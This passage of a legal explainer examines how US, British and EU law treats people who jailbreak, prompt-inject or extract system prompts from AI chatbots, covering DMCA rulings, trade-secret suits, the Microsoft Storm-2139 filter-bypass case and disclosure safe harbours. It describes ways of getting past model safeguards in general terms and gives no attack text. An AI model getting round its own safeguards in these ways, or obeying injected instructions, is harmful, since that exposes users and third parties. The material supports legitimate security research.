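Texas makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without the owner's "effective consent". Consent isn't effective if someone obtained it by deception or used it for a purpose other than the one the owner intended. This rule is close to the reading of federal law that the Supreme Court rejected in Van Buren. A Texas prosecutor could argue that a vendor consents to customers asking questions but not to customers attacking its safeguards.

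Washington State law gives testers much more protection. It defines access "without authorization" as knowingly getting around technological barriers, and excludes "white hat security research", meaning good-faith testing mainly to promote security or safety. Federal prosecutors can decline to charge a researcher as a matter of policy, but Washington's exclusion is written into the law, so prosecutors can't withdraw it.

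## What else can a tester be sued for?

Computer-crime laws mainly concern how a tester got into a system. Other laws cover what she might bypass or take, such as trade secrets, private messages and the digital locks on copyrighted works. A vendor that can't prove unauthorised access may still have a claim under one of these laws, and companies that sue over manipulated models have usually made several claims at once.

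### Breaking a digital lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing roughly means decrypting, bypassing, removing or disabling the measure without the copyright owner's authority. The usual example is breaking the encryption on a film disc, which is illegal even if the person never copies the film. Tucker Law's *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* explains that the law separately bans supplying other people with tools for circumvention.

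A company that wins a claim can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving a loss. If a court treated jailbreaks as circumvention and counted each successful one separately, 30 could cost a tester between $6,000 and $75,000. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

Computer programs are copyrighted works, so companies have been able to use the DMCA against people who find flaws in them. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd said this had often had a "chilling effect" on research (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). The DMCA's permanent exception for security testing applies only if the tester has the system owner's permission.

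Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also adopt temporary exemptions, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. One of these covers good-faith security research, under four main conditions:

- The researcher works on a lawfully acquired device, or on another computer system with its owner's or operator's permission.
- Her only purpose is to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
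- She works in an environment designed to avoid harm to people.
- She uses the results mainly to make that type of device, or its users, safer, and doesn't help anyone infringe copyright.

The first condition is a problem for anyone testing a hosted chatbot, because the model runs on the vendor's computers. The exemption could protect a hobbyist who takes apart a chatbot app on her own phone, but she would need the vendor's permission to test the model behind it, and with that permission she would hardly need the exemption. The exemption also doesn't protect her from claims under other laws, including the CFAA.

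### The 2024 decision on AI research

In 2023 the Copyright Office received a petition for an exemption that would let researchers bypass protections on generative AI models to study bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). The existing exemption for security research probably didn't cover this work, because bias isn't a security flaw. The request later expanded to include research on other unwanted output, such as sexually explicit or infringing material.

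A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, backed the petition. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote letters calling for specific protections. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, favoured one modelled on the exemption for security research. Trade groups representing copyright owners opposed the petition.

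The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, accepted that the trustworthiness of AI mattered but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported her view that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201 of the DMCA. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgment on the merits of the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

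The reasoning helped testers more than the result did. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Office said that it did not regard three common techniques as circumvention:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's guardrails;
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

The Center has reason to present this as a victory, because the Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office for the clarification, but the Office's view makes sense. A vendor that closes an account is deciding whom to serve, which is different from controlling access to a copyrighted work. A jailbroken model also normally writes something new, so the tester hasn't gained access to a work that the vendor was protecting.

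The clarification is weaker than an exemption because a judge may find the Office's view persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. It also doesn't affect other laws, so opening a new account after a ban, for example, is still risky under the CFAA. The Center also warns that breaking encryption to study bias or other non-security problems probably remains illegal.

Despite the Office's view, companies have used the DMCA in lawsuits about AI. Within five months, Microsoft and OpenEvidence had both included DMCA claims in suits over manipulated models. Google later used section 1201 against SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results for other businesses. A judge dismissed that suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile it, as Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *dmca 1201*, a collection of articles on the news site Techdirt. A win for Google would have helped vendors argue that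 their checks against automated use are digital locks. That argument matters to anyone who scripts hundreds of tries to check a repair.

The next round of exemptions is under way. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026 and included requests from Blaze and Bellovin and from Specter to renew the security-research exemption. On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register would recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had met serious opposition, so the security exemption should continue until October 2030. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but it names only the one on repair and doesn't mention AI research. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027.

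### When is a system prompt a trade secret?

Someone who extracts a system prompt may be sued for misappropriating a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

Many system prompts would fail this test. An instruction to be polite and discuss only train tickets is worth little to a competitor. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps. A long prompt that a company has spent months refining so that a model answers doctors' questions accurately is more likely to pass.

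What counts as a reasonable measure is less clear. The operator can point to its terms of service, its filters and the model's instructions not to reveal the prompt. But the law firm Mayer Brown notes that these systems are designed to respond to requests, which people can exploit to extract confidential information. Another firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), asks whether details that a model "freely provides" can still be a trade secret. The law doesn't require perfect secrecy, so one leak wouldn't settle the question. Still, prompt leaks have been well known since 2023, so a company that puts its most valuable text where any customer might extract it by asking questions has taken a foreseeable risk.

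The owner also has to show that the other person acquired, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully. Getting it by "improper means" is wrongful, and the Act's examples include theft, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage. The Act expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how its maker built it.

Asking a chatbot for its prompt resembles both in some ways. A tester can argue that she examined a product she was entitled to use, and that typing questions is the normal way to examine a chatbot. The operator can reply that she used deception to extract what the product was supposed to conceal. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* compares the attack OpenEvidence alleged to a film spy's use of truth serum. The comparison makes the operator's case look stronger than it is, since a chatbot isn't a person who owes anyone confidentiality,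 but courts have found fault with clever methods before. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), the federal appeals court for Florida and neighbouring states held that using a bot to take a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

A plain request that the model answers is hard to call improper. A rival who gives a false identity and keeps trying after repeated refusals has a much weaker defence. A hobbyist who uses her own account but works around a refusal is somewhere between the two, and she can reduce her risk by reporting the leak without publishing the whole prompt. Publication could permanently end the prompt's secrecy, which would give the operator a larger loss to claim and a stronger reason to sue.

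### OpenEvidence's suits against its rivals

On 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence (2025), which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, filed the first prominent American lawsuit over an attempt to extract a system prompt. In a federal court in Massachusetts, it accused its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical of trying to steal its trade secrets to build a "copycat" product. According to the complaint, Pathway carried out dozens of prompt injections, and one of its founders asked for a copy of the "full prompt with exemplars".

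OpenEvidence, which limited its service to medical use, sued Pathway for misappropriating trade secrets, violating the CFAA and breaching its terms of use. It alleged that Pathway gained access by impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). It also accused Pathway of hacking to reach copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). Lawyers and academics found the trade-secret claim the most interesting.

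On 16 June, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra, it argued that OpenEvidence had not shown access to any non-public information, and that prompt injection through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. In a brief, Pathway Medical (2025) also argued that OpenEvidence had identified no trade secret and described no misappropriation. It said that the CFAA does not apply to public websites, that OpenEvidence had not shown that Pathway obtained "computer information", and that the contract claim also failed.

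Pathway's argument about misappropriation was strong. The complaint describes attempts to get the prompt, and a failed attempt to learn a secret isn't enough for a civil claim under the Act. Pathway's other arguments depended more on the alleged impersonation. The Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means, and a service that asks visitors for medical credentials is less public than a LinkedIn profile anyone can read. If OpenEvidence could have proved the impersonation, the case would have been much less about the prompts.

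The court never decided the case. OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint on 21 August, the same month that Doximity, an online network for doctors, announced it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity, and on 23 October it dropped the Pathway case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

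OpenEvidence sued two competitors, Doximity and Veracity Health, in June 2025. It alleged that somebody at Doximity posed as a medical professional to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt, which it called its "crown jewels". Doximity answered in September that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", and by November two of OpenEvidence's rivals were accusing it of a campaign of harassment and defamation, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. The parties in the Veracity suit told a California court on 31 October that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

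A hobbyist can't infer much about their own risk from these cases, because neither the dismissal nor the settlement produced a ruling on whether asking a model for its prompt is improper. The plaintiffs had a reason to sue a competitor, which can use a leaked prompt to take their sales and has money to pay damages.

### Microsoft and the sale of bypassed image generation

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 over a business that relied on other people's accounts. In a complaint filed in Virginia on 19 December 2024, Microsoft accused ten unidentified people of using stolen API keys and custom software to get into its Azure OpenAI service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models, and then getting past the safeguards on image generation.

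Microsoft divided Storm-2139 into creators who made the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who generated images, including sexual pictures of celebrities made without their consent. Information Security Buzz reported that members resold access to the altered service. In early 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft alleged that one of them also had tools that used apparently stolen Google keys.

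CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists six legal claims made by Microsoft. Four were under the CFAA, the DMCA, the Lanham Act (the federal trademark law) and the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress passed to fight organised crime. The other two were under Virginia law, for trespass to chattels (here, interfering with Microsoft's computers) and tortious interference (wrongfully disrupting its business relationships).

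The best-documented result of the case is a temporary restraining order, granted at the start, that let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, as reported in ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services*. The seizure probably helped Microsoft more than damages would, because damages would be hard to collect from people in several countries.

The CFAA and DMCA claims would have been much harder to make without the stolen keys. A person who uses another customer's key has entered an account that isn't hers, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a model's refusal counts as a barrier to access. The racketeering claim depended on an organised scheme, which wouldn't describe one person experimenting in her own account.

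### OpenAI's hacking allegation against The New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, using deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The newspaper's lawyer replied that the Times had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

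OpenAI made the allegation when it asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, and appears never to have turned it into a claim of its own. In 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead. By October 2026 the case had reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide claims without a trial, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026). The allegation therefore didn't stop the newspaper from suing or using what it had found.

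OpenAI had a fair point about the number of attempts. An output that appears once in 10,000 tries is weaker evidence of what ordinary users see than one that appears every time, though it can still prove that the model memorised the text.

The table compares these defendants and the newspaper with a hobbyist who tests through her own account. The entries for Pathway and Storm-2139 describe allegations that no court has tested at trial.

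| | Pathway | Storm-2139 | The New York Times | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | A medical provider's identity | Stolen API keys | Prompts that OpenAI said broke its terms | Her own login |
| Purpose | A competing product | Selling access | Evidence for a lawsuit | Reporting a flaw |
| Main harm alleged | Loss of a commercial advantage | Abuse of the service and of customers' keys | Misleading evidence | Time spent on the report |
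| Outcome | Suit dropped without a ruling | Restraining order | No separate claim | No well-known suit |

A hobbyist can unintentionally make herself look more like the defendants in the first two columns by borrowing a colleague's key, claiming a professional qualification she doesn't have, or charging people for a working jailbreak. A bug bounty is a safer way to earn money from a finding because the vendor has invited the report.

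### Data and images that a test produces

A tester can also be liable for the results of a test, even if she had every right to type the prompt. Suppose again that the hobbyist's doctored message makes a stranger's assistant forward private mail. Besides a CFAA claim, she could face one under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law against intentionally accessing stored messages without authorisation. A successful claimant can recover at least $1,000, though some courts first require proof of actual loss. The stranger might also sue for invasion of privacy under state law.

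These claims generally require intent, so someone who went looking for a stranger's message is in a worse position than someone who received it by accident. The accidental recipient loses some of that advantage if she reads on, keeps copies or publishes what she found. Latvia's government has proposed a draft safe harbour that would let researchers access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery" (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). American testers have no such statutory permission, but staying within that limit would make it easier for them to show good faith.

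Sexual images of children carry a much greater legal risk for a tester, because possessing them is a serious federal crime with no general exemption for research. The law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and a separate law covers obscene drawings and other artificial images. A person charged with possession has a narrow defence if she had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. The defence doesn't cover producing such images, so a tester who deliberately prompts a model for one can't rely on it and should not run that test.

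American law generally doesn't make it a crime to possess a chatbot's instructions for making a bomb. But it is a federal crime to distribute instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent crime, or to give them to someone the distributor knows is planning one. A tester who sends a redacted answer to the vendor has no such intent. If she gave the full answer to someone who had told her about a planned attack, her interest in AI safety would not be a defence.

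## How does the law differ in Britain and the European Union?

Britain's main computer-crime law is broader than the CFAA and has no exemption for research. EU countries share a minimum set of offences, but each decides how far to protect people who look for flaws. A careful hobbyist may therefore have a written exemption in Belgium or Portugal, an assurance from prosecutors in the Netherlands, and very little protection in Britain or Germany.

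### What the Computer Misuse Act forbids

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function intending to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A person can be guilty without obtaining anything or doing any damage. Sending a prompt makes the vendor's computer run a program, which the Act counts as access, so a case about a jailbreak would probably depend on whether the vendor had authorised that access.

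Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do something to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised, with intent to impair the computer, hinder access to data or make data less reliable. Recklessness about causing these effects is also enough, even if the impairment is temporary. The maximum sentence is ten years. The reckless damage offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies only to outsiders with no authorisation, but section 3 does not exempt account holders.

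The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, cites a ruling that data becomes less reliable if a computer records it as coming from the wrong person. Prosecutors could use that ruling against the hobbyist if her doctored message made a stranger's email assistant send mail in the stranger's name.

Under section 3A, it is also an offence to supply an "article", which includes electronic data, while believing that someone is likely to use it for one of these crimes. The text of a jailbreak could qualify if using it were an offence. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the supplier sent the article to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly, so a private report to a vendor is much safer than a public post.

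The Act has no public-interest defence. Prosecutors do weigh the public interest before bringing a charge, but their guidance doesn't list a wish to improve security as a factor. The factors it lists are the damage, financial gain, attempts to hide one's identity, the victim's vulnerability, and the suspect's age and mental health.

Glenn Mangham, a student from near York, got into Facebook's internal network in 2011 and copied its source code, hoping to point out flaws, according to The Register (2012). He pleaded guilty to offences under sections 1 and 3. Facebook spent $200,000 responding, and a judge sentenced him to eight months in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to four. Mangham had previously reported flaws to Yahoo fairly quickly. At the sentencing hearing, he was accused of not being an ethical hacker because he hadn't done the same for Facebook, according to the appeal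 judgment published by Crimeline (2013). A prompt report would not have given him a defence, but it would have made his stated motives easier to believe.

### Is a forbidden prompt "unauthorised"?

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control "access of the kind in question" and no consent from anyone who has that right. A vendor consents to customers using its chatbot, but it could argue that this consent doesn't cover jailbreaking, which its terms forbid.

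The leading British case, Allison, gives that argument some support. An employee was allowed to open certain client accounts, but she knowingly obtained data she had no authority to see and passed it to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords held that section 1 covered her conduct. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the Lords made clear that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of her authority. Anthropic's explicit ban on jailbreaking looks like such a limit. In the United States, by contrast, Van Buren makes it much harder to treat breaking a rule about how people use a service as a crime.

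A tester could respond that Allison concerned data the employee had no right to see, whereas a jailbroken chatbot gives a customer of the service a newly generated answer. She could also cite Bignell, in which two police officers had a computer operator look up information for their private use. They committed no section 1 offence, and the Lords later suggested that this was because the operator had acted within his authority. But a model is a program and has no such authority, so a court would probably treat the tester as the person who made the computer act.

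The argument in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a jailbreak isn't hacking is weaker in Britain, because section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 doesn't require anyone to bypass code restrictions or fake a password. No British court appears to have decided the question. The tester's best protection may be that she must know her access is unauthorised, since recklessness isn't enough. She loses much of that protection if she has read the vendor's ban or received a warning.

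The Act applies if either the tester or the target computer is in the relevant part of the United Kingdom. It therefore covers a hobbyist in Leeds who tests a chatbot that runs entirely in America.

### The proposed British defence

In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) reported. The campaign had sought such a defence for years and called the announcement a breakthrough.

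The details were less encouraging. In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, from people whom officials had briefed, that the defence would have these conditions:

- The researcher must be a British national accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people qualified, or 0.4% of the country's cyber-security workforce.
- The defence covers only scanning of systems that face the internet.
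- The researcher must stop on identifying a vulnerability, without checking whether it is real.
- The researcher must do the work personally and not direct anyone else to do it.

This version would not protect an unaccredited hobbyist. Even an accredited professional probably couldn't use it for a jailbreak, because trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards isn't scanning. The duty to stop would also prevent a tester from repeating an intermittent prompt injection often enough to measure its success rate. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that tying protection to certifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

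The government is reportedly worried that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The industry replies that several other countries, including Belgium and the Netherlands, have less restrictive laws and haven't reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. A defence with conditions on the tester's conduct would address the government's worry more directly than a nationality rule, because a criminal who keeps stolen data or reports nothing would fail those conditions.

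On 9 December 2026 the government launched its National Cyber Action Plan, which again promised the defence. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) says this would let "cyber security companies" test organisations' security without fear of prosecution. According to Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. The government intends to legislate through a National Security Bill, which it had not yet published, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). The May conditions may therefore change, but the reference to companies gives little reason to expect that the defence will cover hobbyists.

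For now, a British tester needs the vendor's permission. In 2025, two British government bodies proposed safeguard-bypass programmes, which would help testers get that permission because a vendor that invites people to attack its safeguards has authorised the access.

### The European minimum

Directive 2013/40, which the EU adopted in August 2013, requires member states to make attacks on information systems a crime. They must punish illegal access, which means intentionally entering all or part of a system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least when the case isn't minor. The maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison. Other articles cover interfering with systems or data, intercepting private transmissions, and supplying tools for these offences.

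It is unclear whether a chatbot's filters count as a "security measure" or, similarly, as a gate in the American sense.

The directive's preamble helps testers more than anything in the British Act. It states that breaching a user policy or terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. It also excludes from criminal liability people who don't know their access is unauthorised and people a company has asked to test its systems. A preamble doesn't bind courts as an article does, but they use it to interpret the law.

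Member states can still decide which cases are minor and punish more than the directive requires. Belgium's main offence, unlike Germany's, doesn't require someone to overcome protection against access. Countries can also permit more, because the directive's definition of "without right" excludes conduct that national law allows. The preamble encourages them to provide legal ways to find and report security gaps, which allows for national safe harbours.

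### Four national approaches

The table compares the conditions in four countries.

| | Belgium | Netherlands | Portugal | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since February 2023, revised in 2024 | Prosecutors' policy since 2013, revised in 2020 | Law in force since April 2026 | 2024 draft, never enacted |
| Prompt report | To the system's owner and the national cyber-security centre | To the owner, as soon as possible | To the owner and the national cyber-security centre | Must intend to tell the operator, the maker or the federal security office |
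| Gain | No demand for payment unless agreed beforehand | No demand for a reward | No economic advantage beyond normal pay | No specific rule |
| Testing | Only what is necessary and proportionate | Only what is necessary, by the least intrusive means | Only what is necessary, with some methods banned | Only what is necessary to find the flaw |
| Publication | Only with the centre's consent | By agreement with the owner | Data obtained must stay confidential | No specific rule |

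Belgium offers the clearest protection. Its exemption from criminal liability covers any person or organisation, including employees who test their own company, according to DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023). A hobbyist needs no accreditation, and the organisation she tests need not have a disclosure programme. Under the 2024 law, she must send a short notice within 24 hours of discovering the flaw and a full report within 72 hours. She may do only what is needed to demonstrate the vulnerability, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *New legal framework for reporting IT vulnerabilities*.

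The main drawback is that she can't publish without the centre's permission, according to HealSecurity's *Belgium launches nationwide safe harbor for ethical hackers*. To keep her exemption, she needs the centre's agreement before holding a vendor to a publication date the way CERT/CC does.

The Dutch approach relies on prosecutors to judge whether the person acted in the public interest, went no further than necessary, and had no less intrusive way to show the flaw. In 2013 a Dutch court used similar reasoning when it fined Henk Krol, a member of parliament, €750 for logging in to a medical laboratory's system with someone else's password to expose its weak security. The court accepted that exposing the problem served the public, but found that he had looked at and printed more patient records than he needed. In The Daily Swig's *New legal protections for security researchers could be the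 strongest*, Valéry Vander Geeten, a lawyer at the Belgian centre, contrasted this non-prosecution policy with Belgium's law. His employer runs the Belgian scheme, so he has an interest in promoting it, but a statutory exemption is stronger because prosecutors can revise their own policy.

Portugal published its exemption on 4 December 2025 in the decree implementing the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cyber-security law. The decree was due to take effect on 3 April 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. Researchers must not act for economic advantage or violate protected personal data, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports. The rule on economic advantage could exclude a hobbyist who hopes for a bounty, although a bounty normally comes with the owner's consent, which Portuguese law also recognises. The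 rule on personal data would be a problem for anyone repeating the 2023 extraction of names and phone numbers from ChatGPT. Portugal also bans social engineering, or deceiving people to get access. This ban probably doesn't apply to a jailbreak, which can look similar but deceives nobody.

In Germany, a court in Jülich fined a freelance programmer €3,000 in January 2024 for using a password he had found in a company's software to open a database of customers' details. A higher court later upheld the conviction. A draft law published by the justice ministry in November 2024 would have treated such access as authorised if the person needed it to find a flaw and intended to report it. The governing coalition collapsed days later, and the draft went no further. In August 2026, the German Informatics Society's *Zeit zu handeln* was still calling for changes to the law and better treatment of volunteer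 researchers. The society's white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), also covers trade-secret and copyright law, which a change to the criminal code alone wouldn't fix.

None of these schemes mentions jailbreaks. NIS2, the basis of the current Belgian law, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product or service that a "cyber threat" can exploit. Under EU law, cyber threats include harm to users and other people. An indirect prompt injection that forwards private mail easily meets this definition. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions might also meet it, because it could harm other people, but one that produces rude language almost certainly doesn't.

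### What European law requires of vendors

The EU's NIS2 directive required each member state to name a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure by October 2024. The coordinator must accept anonymous reports, help finders contact companies, negotiate timetables and manage flaws that affect several companies. The role resembles the Disclosure Coordination Center that researchers proposed in 2025, though a national coordinator can't force a vendor to fix a jailbreak. NIS2 also requires many larger companies in important sectors, including cloud providers, to have procedures for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. The directive doesn't name AI vendors, but a company that hosts AI models may count as a cloud provider.

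The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. Its reporting duties for makers of connected products began on 11 September 2026 (Flack, 2026, *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*). When a maker learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users, and must send the authorities a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

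This reporting duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a finder's report alone doesn't trigger it. The Act's preamble also excludes flaws discovered through good-faith testing. EchoLeak, for example, would not have been reportable on the facts Microsoft gave, because Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by the flaw. From 11 December 2027, the Act will help finders more directly by requiring makers to operate a coordinated disclosure policy and provide a contact address for reports.

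The Act covers hosted AI only in part. It applies to a product and to any remote processing that the maker is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A coding agent installed on a programmer's computer is clearly a product, and the vendor's own model behind it probably counts as remote processing. A chatbot that people use only through a website is probably outside the Act. The email assistant could be harder to classify. If the small company sells an app, the Act covers the app but may not cover the large vendor's model, because the small company neither designed nor controls it.

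The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to protecting people who test models. In its safety and security chapter, companies with the most advanced models promise to give suitable independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing the results. Technical retaliation should include closing an account, which HackerOne's safe harbour doesn't expressly rule out.

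In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication beyond 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. That is about six weeks, close to CERT/CC's 45 days. The company can have longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk.

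OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. A hobbyist benefits only if a company accepts her as an evaluator under criteria the company sets. The promise has the right content, but it does not cover most of the people who test models from ordinary accounts.

### A student in Belgium tests an American chatbot

Suppose a Belgian student finds a universal jailbreak in an American company's chatbot. She uses her own account and does not access anyone else's data. She reports the jailbreak to the company, hears nothing for two months, and then publishes it from Ghent.

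Belgian criminal law applies because the student was in Belgium when she typed the prompts, even if every server was abroad. Belgian law has long treated outsiders differently from people who exceed the access they have. The latter commit the hacking offence only if they intend to defraud or cause harm. The student had an account and wanted to improve safety, so her test was probably not a crime even without the special exemption.

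She may not qualify for the exemption anyway. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium limits it to products, systems and networks located in Belgium, and separately cautions about those wholly or partly abroad. She could argue that the chatbot's app was on her phone in Ghent, but the safeguards she defeated were in the vendor's systems. She also published without the centre's consent. If her test had opened a closed part of the vendor's network, losing the exemption could have mattered a great deal.

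American law can also apply to a Belgian student in Ghent who jailbreaks a chatbot, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers computers in the United States that people reach from abroad. Her risk is lowest if she tests only in her own account. Belgium doesn't extradite its own citizens, but an American charge could still lead to her arrest when she travelled. A foreign student in Ghent wouldn't have that protection, though extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. If the chatbot ran on servers in London, Britain's Computer Misuse Act might apply as well. The Crown Prosecution Service suggests that even passing through a server in England or Wales could link the conduct closely enough to Britain for the Act to apply.

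The vendor could close her account or sue her for breach of contract. EU rules generally require a company to sue a consumer in the courts of the country where she lives, and her country's mandatory consumer protections apply whatever law the contract names. Belgian courts can also refuse to enforce unfair terms, which might include a promise to pay the vendor's legal fees. These rules make an expensive lawsuit in California much less likely. She might lose these protections if she tests products for a living, because a court may no longer regard her as a consumer.

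| Promise | What it could do for the student | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's safe harbour | Rule out a lawsuit by the vendor | May exclude jailbreaks or require consent to publish |
| Belgium's exemption | Remove criminal liability in Belgium | The system is abroad, and she published without consent |
| The US Justice Department's policy | Discourage federal charges | May not treat a jailbreak as a security flaw |
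| The EU code of practice | Protect her account and limit the vendor's delay | She isn't an evaluator the vendor has accepted |

The vendor's safe harbour would have helped the student most, because it applies across borders as long as the complaint comes from the vendor. She needed to read it before testing and check its rule on publication before posting.

She could also have gone to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium when the vendor didn't answer. It acts as an intermediary between finders and vendors at either side's request, even for cases outside the legal procedure. It could have pressed the company for a reply and a publication date. If the company still refused to respond, she would have had a dated record of her efforts.

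## Should a jailbreak that cannot be fully fixed be published?

The Belgian student waited two months for an answer and then published. Someone who waits for a jailbreak to be completely fixed could end up never publishing, but publishing sooner may reveal a method that still works.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating publication as a single act. A finder can announce that a jailbreak exists, say what it makes the model do, describe the technique in general terms, or post the exact text. A good reason to withhold the text may not justify hiding that the jailbreak exists.

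### The argument for withholding

The argument for delaying publication has three premises: publication helps people who want to misuse the model, private notice lets the vendor reduce the harm, and delay does users little harm. Someone who accepts all three should tell only the vendor, at least for a while.

Publishing a jailbreak helps a misuser only if it gives them something they didn't already have, and often it doesn't. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026. Eleven jailbreaks that 0DIN already knew about worked on the first day. That was far fewer than the 91 that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or the 130 on Opus 4.7, but publishing a twelfth would still have given a misuser little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens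 to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

These were specialists, though, and a novice may be unable to find a jailbreak that a specialist can easily rediscover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Such a group already has some jailbreaks, but a reliable published one would save it work.

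The danger also depends on what the model can do. A jailbreak that draws insults from a weak chatbot is harmless, but 0DIN's results show that an old jailbreak can work on a much stronger model released later, and by then the finder can't take back a published prompt. The first premise is therefore strong for a jailbreak that is hard to find and gives access to dangerous abilities, and weak for most others.

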